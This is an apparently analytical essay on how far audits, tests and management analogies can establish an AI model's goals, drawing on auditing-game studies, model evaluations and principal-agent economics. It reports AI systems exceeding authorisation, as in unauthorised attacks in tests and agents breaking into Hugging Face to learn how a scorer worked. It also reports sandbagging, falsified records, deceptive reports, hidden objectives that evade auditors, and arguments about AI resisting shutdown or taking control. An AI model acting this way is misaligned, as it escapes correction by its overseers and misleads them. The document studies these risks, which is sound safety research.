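Trhlik and colleagues found that the answers models gave without any task had a pattern of their own and were often an outlier, so they can't be assumed to show the models' real preferences. They also could not tell whether the task changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what the user wanted. A model could adapt its answers to a task without changing its preferences, as a novelist can write a murderer's monologue without changing her mind about murder. If the models were doing this, their choices are better evidence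 about school essays and Reddit posts than about the models' own goals.

Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, meaning what a model says it would prefer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found substantial gaps between what models say they value and what they choose or do. Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models' answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, matched their fitted utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is much better than chance if there are many paintings, but it leaves many choices unexplained. Naming a painting is also still a statement about what the model would do, which is weaker evidence of its goals than what it actually does.

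### What auditors find inside a model

As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, or weighted sums of activations, to predict the utilities they had fitted. In larger models the probes explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the preferences seem to correspond to something inside the model. But the researchers trained the probes on the model's choices, and probes of this kind can't reveal a goal that doesn't show in those choices.

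Experts disagreed in 2025 about whether interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could reveal its goals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was hopeful that it could give people reliable assurance about models. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought it useful but doubted that it would reliably expose a deceptive model. The most direct evidence comes from auditing games, in which one group plants a goal or behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

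In a 2025 game at Anthropic, four teams of auditors tried to find the hidden objective of a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the model's designers did not intend. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This was encouraging, but the game included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the auditors would have wrongly reported one.

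People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent that held hundreds of parallel conversations with a model found seven of ten planted behaviours.

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught the behaviour either by showing the model examples of it or by having the model read invented documents describing it. They then used weaker or stronger training to stop the model from confessing. An auditing agent questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses about what was hidden.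 It succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the most successful tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than in the usual chat format. The tool does not require access to activations.

Tools that used the activations were less helpful. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models that had read documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the models that had learned from examples and received the same weaker training, and they reduced the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

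A tool can reduce an agent's success at finding a planted behaviour, because the agent still has to turn the tool's clues into a hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests and presenting it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can label, detected a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was close to the secret, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have.

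In other cases the tools helped a great deal. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user raised specific legislation. Using conversation alone, the agent detected one of them in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe activations in words. It succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that did not examine the model's internals.

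Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor, and they expect that stronger auditors may make better use of the tools. They also warn that their models may be too easy to audit, because this kind of narrow training changes a small part of a model that is easy to interpret. A goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the model.

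At detection rates like these, an audit that finds nothing is limited evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit detects it 58 per cent of the time and never reports one in a model that has none. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. On the hardest group in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 8 per cent. Real auditors would also have to decide which of their ten guesses was correct.

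Much of the difficulty comes from concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide this. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two benign models.

Auditors did far worse against people who were trying to defeat them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied hidden abilities rather than hidden goals. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. It also gave models harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly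 flagging the other three. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also reacted to the harmless oddities, and the auditors could not tell which readings to trust.

In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training a model on a single correct answer fully restored the performance of both guilty models. But it sometimes improved the innocent ones too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any underperformance, even if they can't tell which models are guilty. Developers may sometimes be able to correct a problem without diagnosing it. This is easier when they know what good performance looks like, as on a test with correct answers, than when they are looking for an unknown goal.

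So far the evidence supports Nanda's caution. Interpretability has helped auditors find particular secrets, but nobody has shown that it can confirm a model has none. These audits don't show what better methods might achieve, or that studying a model only from the outside is enough.

### What models do in tests and in use

An overseer who mainly wants to know whether a model will stay within its instructions can test this by giving it tasks. The main difficulty is that the model may recognise the test. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which frontier models showed some awareness of being evaluated and behaved differently as a result.

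In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release that month. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes the results. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the ground that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

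The institute cautioned that awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced the model's behaviour. It is hard to say in which direction. A model that wants to pass may behave better when it suspects a test, and so look safer than it is, while a model that thinks nothing real is at stake may behave worse. To correct for the effect, testers would need to know how often the model recognised the simulation and how that changed its behaviour.

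Different tests of the same model can also give seemingly conflicting results. OpenAI reported that, in its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In the institute's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be correct, because the institute tested a specialised kind of task without OpenAI's standard safeguards. But neither supports a general claim that GPT-6 Astra cares more, or less, than GPT-5.6 Sol about staying within its instructions.

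Watching how AI systems behave in real use avoids the artificiality of a test, but people have to work out the motive afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, although the obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, 2026).

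The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. The sequence of events supports the investigators' conclusion. Days before the attack, the agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers and reject any obtained improperly. They therefore had no need to steal answers, but information about the scorer might have helped them.

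As METR understands it, the agents were wrong and OpenAI had set up no such check. Someone who knew that the agents wanted to pass and how the scorer really worked would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. To explain the attack, the investigators had to find out what the agents believed as well as what they wanted, which was possible only because the agents had written so much down.

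Even this evidence leaves the agents' goals uncertain. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by taking part in experiments to produce information for the others. An agent that cared only about passing its own test would have no obvious reason to do this. They may have valued the group's success, expected to benefit later, or treated other agents' requests as instructions. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The inquiry did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

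Redwood Research lists several weaknesses in the evidence. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, which is a serious fault when analysing motives. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, although the investigators found only small and obvious cases. The investigators also had no access to the model behind the other 95 per cent or so of the agents, so they couldn't test it in new situations to distinguish between the rival explanations, as Langosco and colleagues had done with their game-playing agent.

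On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of GPT-6 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision did not depend on knowing the model's motive. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

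GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The model might have prioritised finishing over permission, misjudged what users would allow, or learned that a confident report earned more reward than an accurate one. OpenAI could shelve it without knowing which explanation was true, because the behaviour was unacceptable in any case.

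OpenAI will need to know more to repair the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will investigate the root cause, keep the underlying model for future versions and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. If the model was deceptive because it had learned to give reports that earned reward, further rewarding honest-looking reports could make them honest or only more convincing.

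### Which claims about a model's goals the evidence supports

People can now make well-supported claims about a model's tendencies if they state the conditions. For example, they can reasonably say that a model usually ranks saving a life above receiving money, since that broad order held in every task Trhlik and colleagues tried. The claim that GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones is much weaker, because it treats one measurement as a fixed property of the model.

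It is easier to support a claim that a model has a particular fault than a claim that it has none. One well-documented run in which a model knowingly exceeds its instructions shows that it can do so. A thousand runs without incident show that such behaviour is probably rare in similar situations, provided that the model did not recognise the runs as tests and the testers would have noticed a violation. Those runs are much weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a situation the testers could not stage, such as one in which it has real power.

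Investigators can make claims about why a model did something when they have detailed records, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. These claims mostly concern subgoals. The evidence that the agents wanted to understand the scorer is fairly good, but nobody knows what, if anything, they wanted for its own sake.

No method yet supports the claim that a given model has no harmful goal, or that there is something it would never sacrifice. The audits that came closest to a reliable result were of models that did not try to hide their goals. If a model's training taught it to hide its goals, an audit that finds nothing harmful is modest evidence that the model has no harmful goal. That evidence would be weaker still if the system understood the audit better than the auditors did.

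## The comparison with managing a team

Audits cannot yet show that a language model has no harmful goal. Companies hire people without this assurance, since job interviews can't provide it either, and mostly get the work they pay for. Yann LeCun's prediction that people will be the boss of superintelligent systems relies on this experience. According to Shibu, LeCun expects everyone to have "a staff of superintelligent, beautiful people kind of working for us", and says he likes working with people who are smarter than he is.

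In the post that The Decoder quotes, LeCun addressed the worry that such a staff would want the boss's job. He argued that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become its boss. People rise because of a drive to dominate, he said, which varies from person to person and has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". In his view, people would stay in charge however intelligent AI became, because they would design it without that drive and set its goals.

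LeCun is right that a clever system need not enjoy power, but it could still seek power as a means to something else. Bostrom's pi calculator, for example, gathers computers to find more digits of pi. Similarly, a scientist with no taste for office politics may take over her department if that is the only way to save her laboratory. LeCun's argument therefore depends on people succeeding in giving machines goals that taking power would not help them achieve. The comparison with staff doesn't show that they will, so his technical design for doing this has to be judged separately.

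The comparison is more useful for showing that managers don't rely on their employees' goals alone. They have ways to get good work from people without knowing what those people are thinking, and some of these might work on AI.

### What managers use in place of prediction

Suppose a woman who can't cook owns a restaurant and hires a chef. She can't predict what he will do with a crate of artichokes. She chose him after tasting his food and calling his last employer. She gives him instructions about the menu and budget, and monitors him by reading reviews and checking invoices. She can offer him a bonus or dismiss him. If he steals from the till, he can be prosecuted.

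Economists call the owner the principal, because she delegates the task, and the chef the agent, because he carries it out. Much of their work on such relationships is about incentives. An incentive can replace prediction, as the following example shows.

A newspaper critic is coming to dinner. If the chef works as usual, the chance of a good review is 0.5. If he makes a special effort, it is 0.8, but the effort costs him 3, counting in hundreds of pounds. The owner can't see how hard he is working, so she offers him a bonus of b for a good review. On average he gains 0.8b − 3 if he makes the effort and 0.5b if he doesn't. The effort is worth his while if

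0.8b − 3 ≥ 0.5b

which means that b must be at least 10, or £1,000.

With a bonus of 10, the owner pays 8 on average for effort that costs the chef 3. If she could watch him work, she could pay him just 3 for it. The other 5 is an agency rent, the extra an agent can collect because the principal can't see everything he knows and does.

The owner needs to know what the chef wants, even though she doesn't need to predict his dishes. If money matters half as much to him as she thinks, the bonus has to be 20. If a rival has secretly promised him 6 for a bad review, it has to be 16, and an offer of 10 will fail. If he doesn't care about money at all, no bonus will work. Incentives therefore can't replace knowledge of an agent's goals, because the principal needs some of that knowledge to design the incentives. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic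 systems*, say the same of AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision. Anyone who wants to realign such an agent's incentives has to understand what motivates it, or assume that it responds to the same things people do.

### Choosing staff and telling them what to do

A restaurant owner hiring a chef can assume, without checking, that almost any applicant wants to be paid, gets tired and would hate to go to prison. She can also rely on references that describe work much like the job she is offering. A company choosing a superintelligence could not assume any of those traits, and it would have little evidence from similar work, since any long record would belong to weaker systems.

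Employers of AI have one advantage over managers of people, because they can test a model by giving it the same task a thousand times. However, the model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, proposes rules for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another. Agents would build reputations based on a public record of past work that nobody can alter. Because an agent could inflate a simple score by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs, the paper also suggests signed credentials, each certifying a particular skill, and a further score for how the agent went about its work. This would help somebody who needs a legal translator, but it would not expose an agent like Arvan's language model, which behaves well only until it gains power.

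AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reproduces a much less comfortable picture of hiring from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. An eight-year-old with no real adult allies inherits a company worth about a trillion dollars and must hire someone to run it. Cotra compares him to people who try to train systems much smarter than themselves by rewarding what looks good to them. The boy can reject a candidate who is rude or can't explain what the company does. But a dishonest candidate can work out what an eight-year-old thinks a good manager sounds like, and may give a better interview than an honest one.

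Managers also get some protection from hiring different people. Suppose that one employee in ten is dishonest and that five have to approve every large payment. If each employee's honesty is independent of the others', the chance that all five are dishonest is one in 100,000. If the five are instead copies of one AI model, and one model in ten is dishonest, the chance is one in ten, because the copies are all honest or all dishonest. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little variety among agents makes their failures more likely to coincide. Using models from several developers would help, but if those models learned from similar data in similar ways, it would help less than the first calculation suggests.

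Instructions have gaps, whether they are given to people or AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to turn this into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which websites are acceptable, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it may hire others to help. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares such gaps to those in contracts, which can never cover every case. The rewards that developers use in training are incomplete in the same way, so even if an agent is optimising something, "we cannot be sure what" it is.

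A human employee fills the gaps in instructions with common sense, professional custom and a fear of getting into trouble. Present language models probably know as much about custom as most employees, because they have read so much human writing, but it is unclear whether they will act on it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that staff carry out without asking whether they should. Current models have a wide zone because they tend to comply with any request that doesn't set off a safety filter. If one agent passes a task to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding can reach the third without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and query orders that are allowed but odd. Good employees do this, which is one reason their managers can give vague instructions.

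### Watching the work

Kolt, who teaches law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubts that the usual ways of governing agents will transfer well to AI. Monitoring was already difficult before AI. A company that hires an outside engineer because it lacks his expertise may not be able to tell whether he followed the safety standards. Some decisions, such as an investment adviser's choice of shares, can't be judged at the time.

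AI agents work faster and at a larger scale than a human team, and they tend to do things nobody thought of. Kolt cites three other legal scholars, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who consider it almost contradictory to ask people to monitor systems meant to outperform people.

This is too strong as a general rule, since people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. The restaurant owner can judge a soufflé by tasting it, even if she couldn't make one, although she may not discover for years that the chef has been storing the fish badly.

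Machines are also easier to watch than people in some respects. Kolt notes that developers can make an AI agent keep a detailed record of everything it does. Many models also write out their reasoning, whereas the owner cannot read the chef's thoughts. But Tomašev and colleagues caution that what a model writes does not always match its internal processing.

The natural way to handle the volume is to have AI agents monitor other AI agents. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous. The monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and if people come to trust the arrangement, a failure could do wide and lasting damage. Human managers similarly hire auditors to check other people's work, but they can usually understand an auditor's report and sue over it. AI Impacts quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that people would find it increasingly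 hard to control events directly once machines did nearly all productive work, including management.

### Pay and dismissal

A bonus can't motivate an agent that doesn't want it. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. Developers might one day build an AI that does care about money, so that people could pay it, but Kolt thinks this could make matters worse. He cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that it would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to deal with. For example, an AI that wanted to be rich would have a reason to overcharge its user.

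Kolt also objects that incentives address the wrong problem. Bonuses can discourage a disloyal chief executive from enriching himself at the shareholders' expense, but they can't give an AI customer service agent the competence to state the right refund policy. Lack of competence was a fair description of most AI failures when he wrote, but it fits the events of 2026 less well. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were very capable systems that overstepped their limits.

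Unlike employers, developers can shape what an agent wants before it starts work. A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* argued that people will delegate to AI this way instead of using contracts. The commenter added that the chosen motives would act as a self-enforcing "contract", because a system generally has reason to preserve its own motives. If developers could choose those motives reliably, a superintelligent AI would be easier to manage than human staff. But training doesn't reliably produce the intended goal, as the game-playing agents that ran past the coin showed, and a system that preserves its motives would preserve unintended ones too.

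Dismissal works on the chef because he can be replaced and will leave when the owner tells him to. Kolt expects both to be less certain with AI. An organisation may lose a great deal by switching off a system that runs something important, and a capable system might resist. Giving AI agents a wish to keep their jobs, so that the threat of dismissal would motivate them, would also give them a reason to resist being switched off. Replacing one copy of a model with another would achieve nothing if the fault lay in the model.

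### Relying on the law

If the chef steals, he faces a fine or prison. Kolt can't see how either would deter an AI that values neither money nor freedom. In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey find that each purpose of legal remedies, including compensating victims, expressing moral judgment, and deterring others, runs into difficulties when the wrongdoer is a robot.

Courts can still punish the people behind an AI system. Gabison and Xian explain that under American law a principal may be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or supervising it badly, and in some relationships for whatever harm the agent does in the course of its work. This liability gives companies a reason to take care, but it doesn't help them work out which systems are safe, and it offers little protection against a disaster that courts would not survive.

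The economist Robin Hanson puts much more faith in the law, but for a different purpose. In *Prefer Law to Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country of their choice. They would want a place where people valued their skills, where they could buy good things cheaply, and where they needn't fear for their lives or property, and few would check how the population had answered a survey of values. Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots in the same way, because what robots want hardly matters if they mainly get it by trading under a law that both sides accept.

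For a future in which robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson compares the choice to picking a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they depend on the locals' respect for property. He expects human savings to buy a comfortable life if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people.

Most of the argument depends on that condition, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* helps explain why. A creature able to take people's property would seem to have reason to do so if its gain from the property, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the people might produce with it. Suppose a machine could make 100 out of a piece of land on which its human owner makes 20. If taking the land costs 30, the machine gains 70 by theft and at most 20 by trading with the owner. If taking it costs 90, because other machines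 would punish the thief, theft gains only 10 and the owner is safe.

So people would be safe if the machines needed the law for their own dealings and could not make an exception for humans. The second condition is doubtful, because European empires enforced contracts among their own merchants while taking land from people whose claims their courts did not recognise. The machines could do the same if humans were easy to tell apart from machines and too weak to resist.

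Even if Hanson is right, his argument doesn't support LeCun's. The retired couple have kept their savings, but they aren't the boss of the country they live in and no longer decide what it will be like. Some people might settle for that, and it may be easier to achieve than control.

### Large gaps in intelligence and speed

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has often asked how many examples people can name of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. His best example is a baby controlling its mother, and he says it took a lot of evolution to make that possible.

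In the offices LeCun uses as an example, many managers are less intelligent than the people they manage, but the gap is small. A manager who is less clever than her engineers can still follow most of what they say, and they need the salary she pays them. These cases show that a modest gap doesn't prevent control, but they are little evidence about a gap as large as the one between the mother and baby in Hinton's example.

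Even the baby is in control only in a limited sense. It can get fed by crying, but it can't stop its mother from having it vaccinated. It also can't choose her, instruct her, inspect her work or dismiss her, as a manager could. It does well because she cares about it, and Hinton has suggested that developers should try to build something like a mother's care into AI. His example therefore supports getting a machine's goals right, but not the idea that people could manage a machine whose goals were wrong.

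Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, is more concerned about speed. His *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. *Control Inversion* (2025) compares people in charge of such systems to a chief executive who runs at a fiftieth of her company's speed. According to Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, several working weeks would go by each time she slept, and her well-meaning staff would find ways around her until the company ran itself in practice.

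At that ratio, an eight-hour night lasts 400 hours for the company, or ten working weeks of 40 hours. A one-hour meeting with her takes the staff 50 hours. If she goes on holiday for a fortnight, they wait almost two years for an answer.

The example is useful because nobody in it is disloyal. The staff may share the chief executive's goals and still decide that she wouldn't want them to sit idle for ten weeks waiting for approval they are fairly sure she would give. Each of these shortcuts is reasonable, but together they mean that she keeps her title and no longer controls the company.

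Slow principals do keep some control in real life, however. The shareholders of a large company may meet only once a year, but they keep a few decisions for themselves, such as who sits on the board and whether to sell the company, and leave the rest to the managers. The slow chief executive could likewise insist that nobody build a new factory without her signature. The rule would be expensive, and rivals without it would overtake her, so it would last longer if the law imposed it on everyone. Shareholders can also rely on auditors and judges who work at the same speed as the managers they check. People in charge of fast machines would need other fast machines for that job, and would again face the problem of trusting the monitors.

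### What economists know about clever agents

Hanson thinks such fears ignore what economists have learned about delegation. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* replies to Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as making a profit or reducing complaints to the police. Over time, these measures would diverge from what people want, and some systems would learn to seek influence for themselves, until people could no longer change course.

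Hanson read this as a prediction that smarter agents will collect so much more in agency rents that their principals end up worse off. He knew of nothing in the economic literature to support that. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results depend more on luck, when an agent has few substitutes and when agents can easily coordinate. They haven't found that it gets harder when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the resulting rents are modest. Hanson said it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers would do better with stupid ones.

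Hanson is right that even an infinitely intelligent chef will still make the effort for a bonus of 10, but this is because the model gives him only two options. Suppose a cleverer chef realises something the owner didn't anticipate, that he can bribe the critic, which costs him 1 and guarantees a good review. With a bonus of 10 he gains 9 by bribery and 5 by honest effort, so he bribes the critic. A larger bonus makes things worse, because it widens the gap between what he gains by bribery and by honest effort.

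Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and consulted economists who work on contracts, but found little research that applies to this case. The vast majority of models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. That assumption rules out surprises, so these models can't show whether a superintelligence would surprise its owners. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce any contract, which is doubtful if the agent is more powerful than the police. The results also change a lot with small changes in the assumptions, so a finding about one kind of agent may not hold for another.

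They don't conclude that Christiano is right. When they asked him, he said his scenario didn't need unusually high rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones, as human agents do, and gradually build up enough influence to cause trouble later. Principal-agent models describe how much an agent can collect, but not whether he spends it on something harmless or dangerous.

Carlier and Davidson also suggest that people would soon notice if they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using them. A reader of their essay doubted this, with good reason, since the restaurant owner would keep employing the chef as long as the reviews were good.

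Hanson complained that they had overstated his position. He had said only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI will be radically different from the agents economists have studied. He later commented on Overcoming Bias that some models pair an imperfectly rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't show huge extra rents. These models are evidence for his view, but there are few of them and they don't include agents who can overthrow the principal.

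Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, took up Hanson's example in *And the AI would have got away with it too* and pointed out that advisers have sometimes deposed the child rulers they served. Economists rarely if ever list this among the problems with delegation. One reader suggested checking whether advisers deposed child monarchs more often than adult emperors. If they didn't, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser may not matter much. This is a sensible test, although a child's advisers are still human, and other adults with armies may have reasons to protect the child.

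Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent worse to employ. Most people would prefer a clever surgeon, for example. But the economic results come from situations where the principal knows the options and somebody stronger than the agent enforces the rules. Both conditions might fail with a superintelligence. Economists haven't found a problem in that case, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because so few have looked.

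### People who supervise AI agents now

People already manage teams of AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues apply to these teams the idea of span of control, which is the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. They consider it crucial to find out how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The number will vary with the task, and they expect critical work to need closer and more expensive oversight than routine work. They also report that people who read long records of a model's reasoning and keep switching between tasks become unreliable at spotting errors.

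Supervision gets harder as the agents produce more. Suppose a supervisor can check 40 pieces of work a day, her agents produce 400, and one piece in a hundred is harmful. If she picks at random and never makes a mistake, she will miss 3.6 of the 4 harmful pieces on average. If the agents double their output and the share of harmful work stays the same, she will miss an average of 7.6 out of 8. Checking faster would help only if she didn't start to overlook things.

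She can do much better by choosing what to check. If only 20 of the 400 pieces could do irreversible harm, she has time to check each of those twice. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this kind of sorting. They would let trusted agents do unimportant, easily reversed work on their own, and require human approval for some of the rest. Before delegating a task, people would split it into parts small enough for a person or program to verify. Each agent would receive only the permissions it needs for its task, could pass only some of them to its own helpers, and would lose them automatically if it behaved suspiciously.

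These precautions resemble the way a bank treats its cashiers more than the way a restaurant owner treats her chef. The bank doesn't need to know what any cashier wants, so the precautions are the most promising part of the comparison for anyone who can't tell what a machine wants. But they have limits. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some work, such as open-ended research, is hard to verify and needs either a highly trusted agent or a lot of expensive labour. Parts of a task that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, as with two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed. The precautions also fail if agents can get around their permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate.

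In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI and specifying its tasks. They compare AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which took over much of the physical labour while people operated and monitored them. They also think companies will find badly controlled AI too unreliable to be profitable.

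This is plausible for systems whose failures are visible and expensive to the company that uses them. A firm will soon stop using an agent that loses its invoices, but it has less reason to stop using one that makes money by harming others. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will surpass human abilities in the way the argument from unpredictability assumes, so their forecast can't show that people could supervise a superintelligence. The example of a crane can't show this either, because a crane is far stronger than its operator but doesn't decide what to lift.

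## When it is rational to delegate without knowing the agent's goals

A bank can employ a cashier without knowing his goals, because it limits how much he can take. Whether people could reasonably delegate to an AI on similar terms is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that people already delegate to agents whose goals differ from their own. Investors use advisers even though they would rather not pay the fees, and patients see doctors who spend less time on each case than the patient would like. They do so because they gain more from the agent's competence than they lose from the difference in goals.

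### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann and colleagues base the decision whether to delegate on three facts about the agent, and the principal may be uncertain about all of them. Accuracy is how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth. Alignment is how closely its goals match the principal's. Reach is the range of problems it can access and the actions it can take.

One of their examples weighs accuracy against alignment. Alice must decide whether to open a box that will cost her £5, pay her £3 or pay her £8, each with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gains £2 on average. Bob has learned one of the two amounts that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her goals, she would average £2.33 by leaving the decision to him.

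But when Bob opens the box, his own payoff is either £4 higher than Alice's or £3 lower, with equal probability. If it is higher, he opens the box every time. If it is lower, he opens it only when he knows that doing so won't cost her £5. Alice then averages £1.92, slightly less than she would get alone, because Bob's different goals cost her 42p and his knowledge is worth only 33p to her.

In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals but different options. Alice faces one of three kinds of box at random and averages 67p. Bob can also get two other kinds, which never lose money, and averages £1.90. Alice should therefore delegate to him, even if he charges her £1. Herrmann and colleagues add that if an agent's worst option were better for Alice than her own best option, she should delegate even if the agent were trying to hurt her.

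An agent's greater reach can also make delegation worse. Suppose Bob had access to a sixth kind of box, which paid him and cost Alice money. Only a sixth of his decisions would involve it, but if it cost her more than £5.50 each time, she would do better on her own.

### Delegating every decision

The most demanding case is a principal who would hand over any decision whatever. If she and the agent have the same goals, she needs what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect the same:

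E(X | the agent expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal would delegate every decision to an agent with her goals if and only if she totally trusts it.

Suppose the world is in state *a* or state *b*, and the principal thinks each equally likely. If the state is *a*, the agent assigns probability 0.8 to *a*. If it is *b*, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to *b*. The principal can bet on either state, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she chooses the bet herself, her expected gain is zero either way. The agent will bet on the true state, so she expects to gain 1 by delegating. She totally trusts this agent, because in both states its beliefs are closer to the truth than hers.

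An agent can be much more accurate than its principal and still not deserve total trust. Suppose an agent is right 90 per cent of the time but always thinks it is 99 per cent likely to be right. It will accept a bet that wins 1 if it is right and loses 50 if it is wrong, because it expects to gain 0.49. The principal would lose 4.1 on average. She could still let it make small bets. An agent may also have reasons to misstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates to it.

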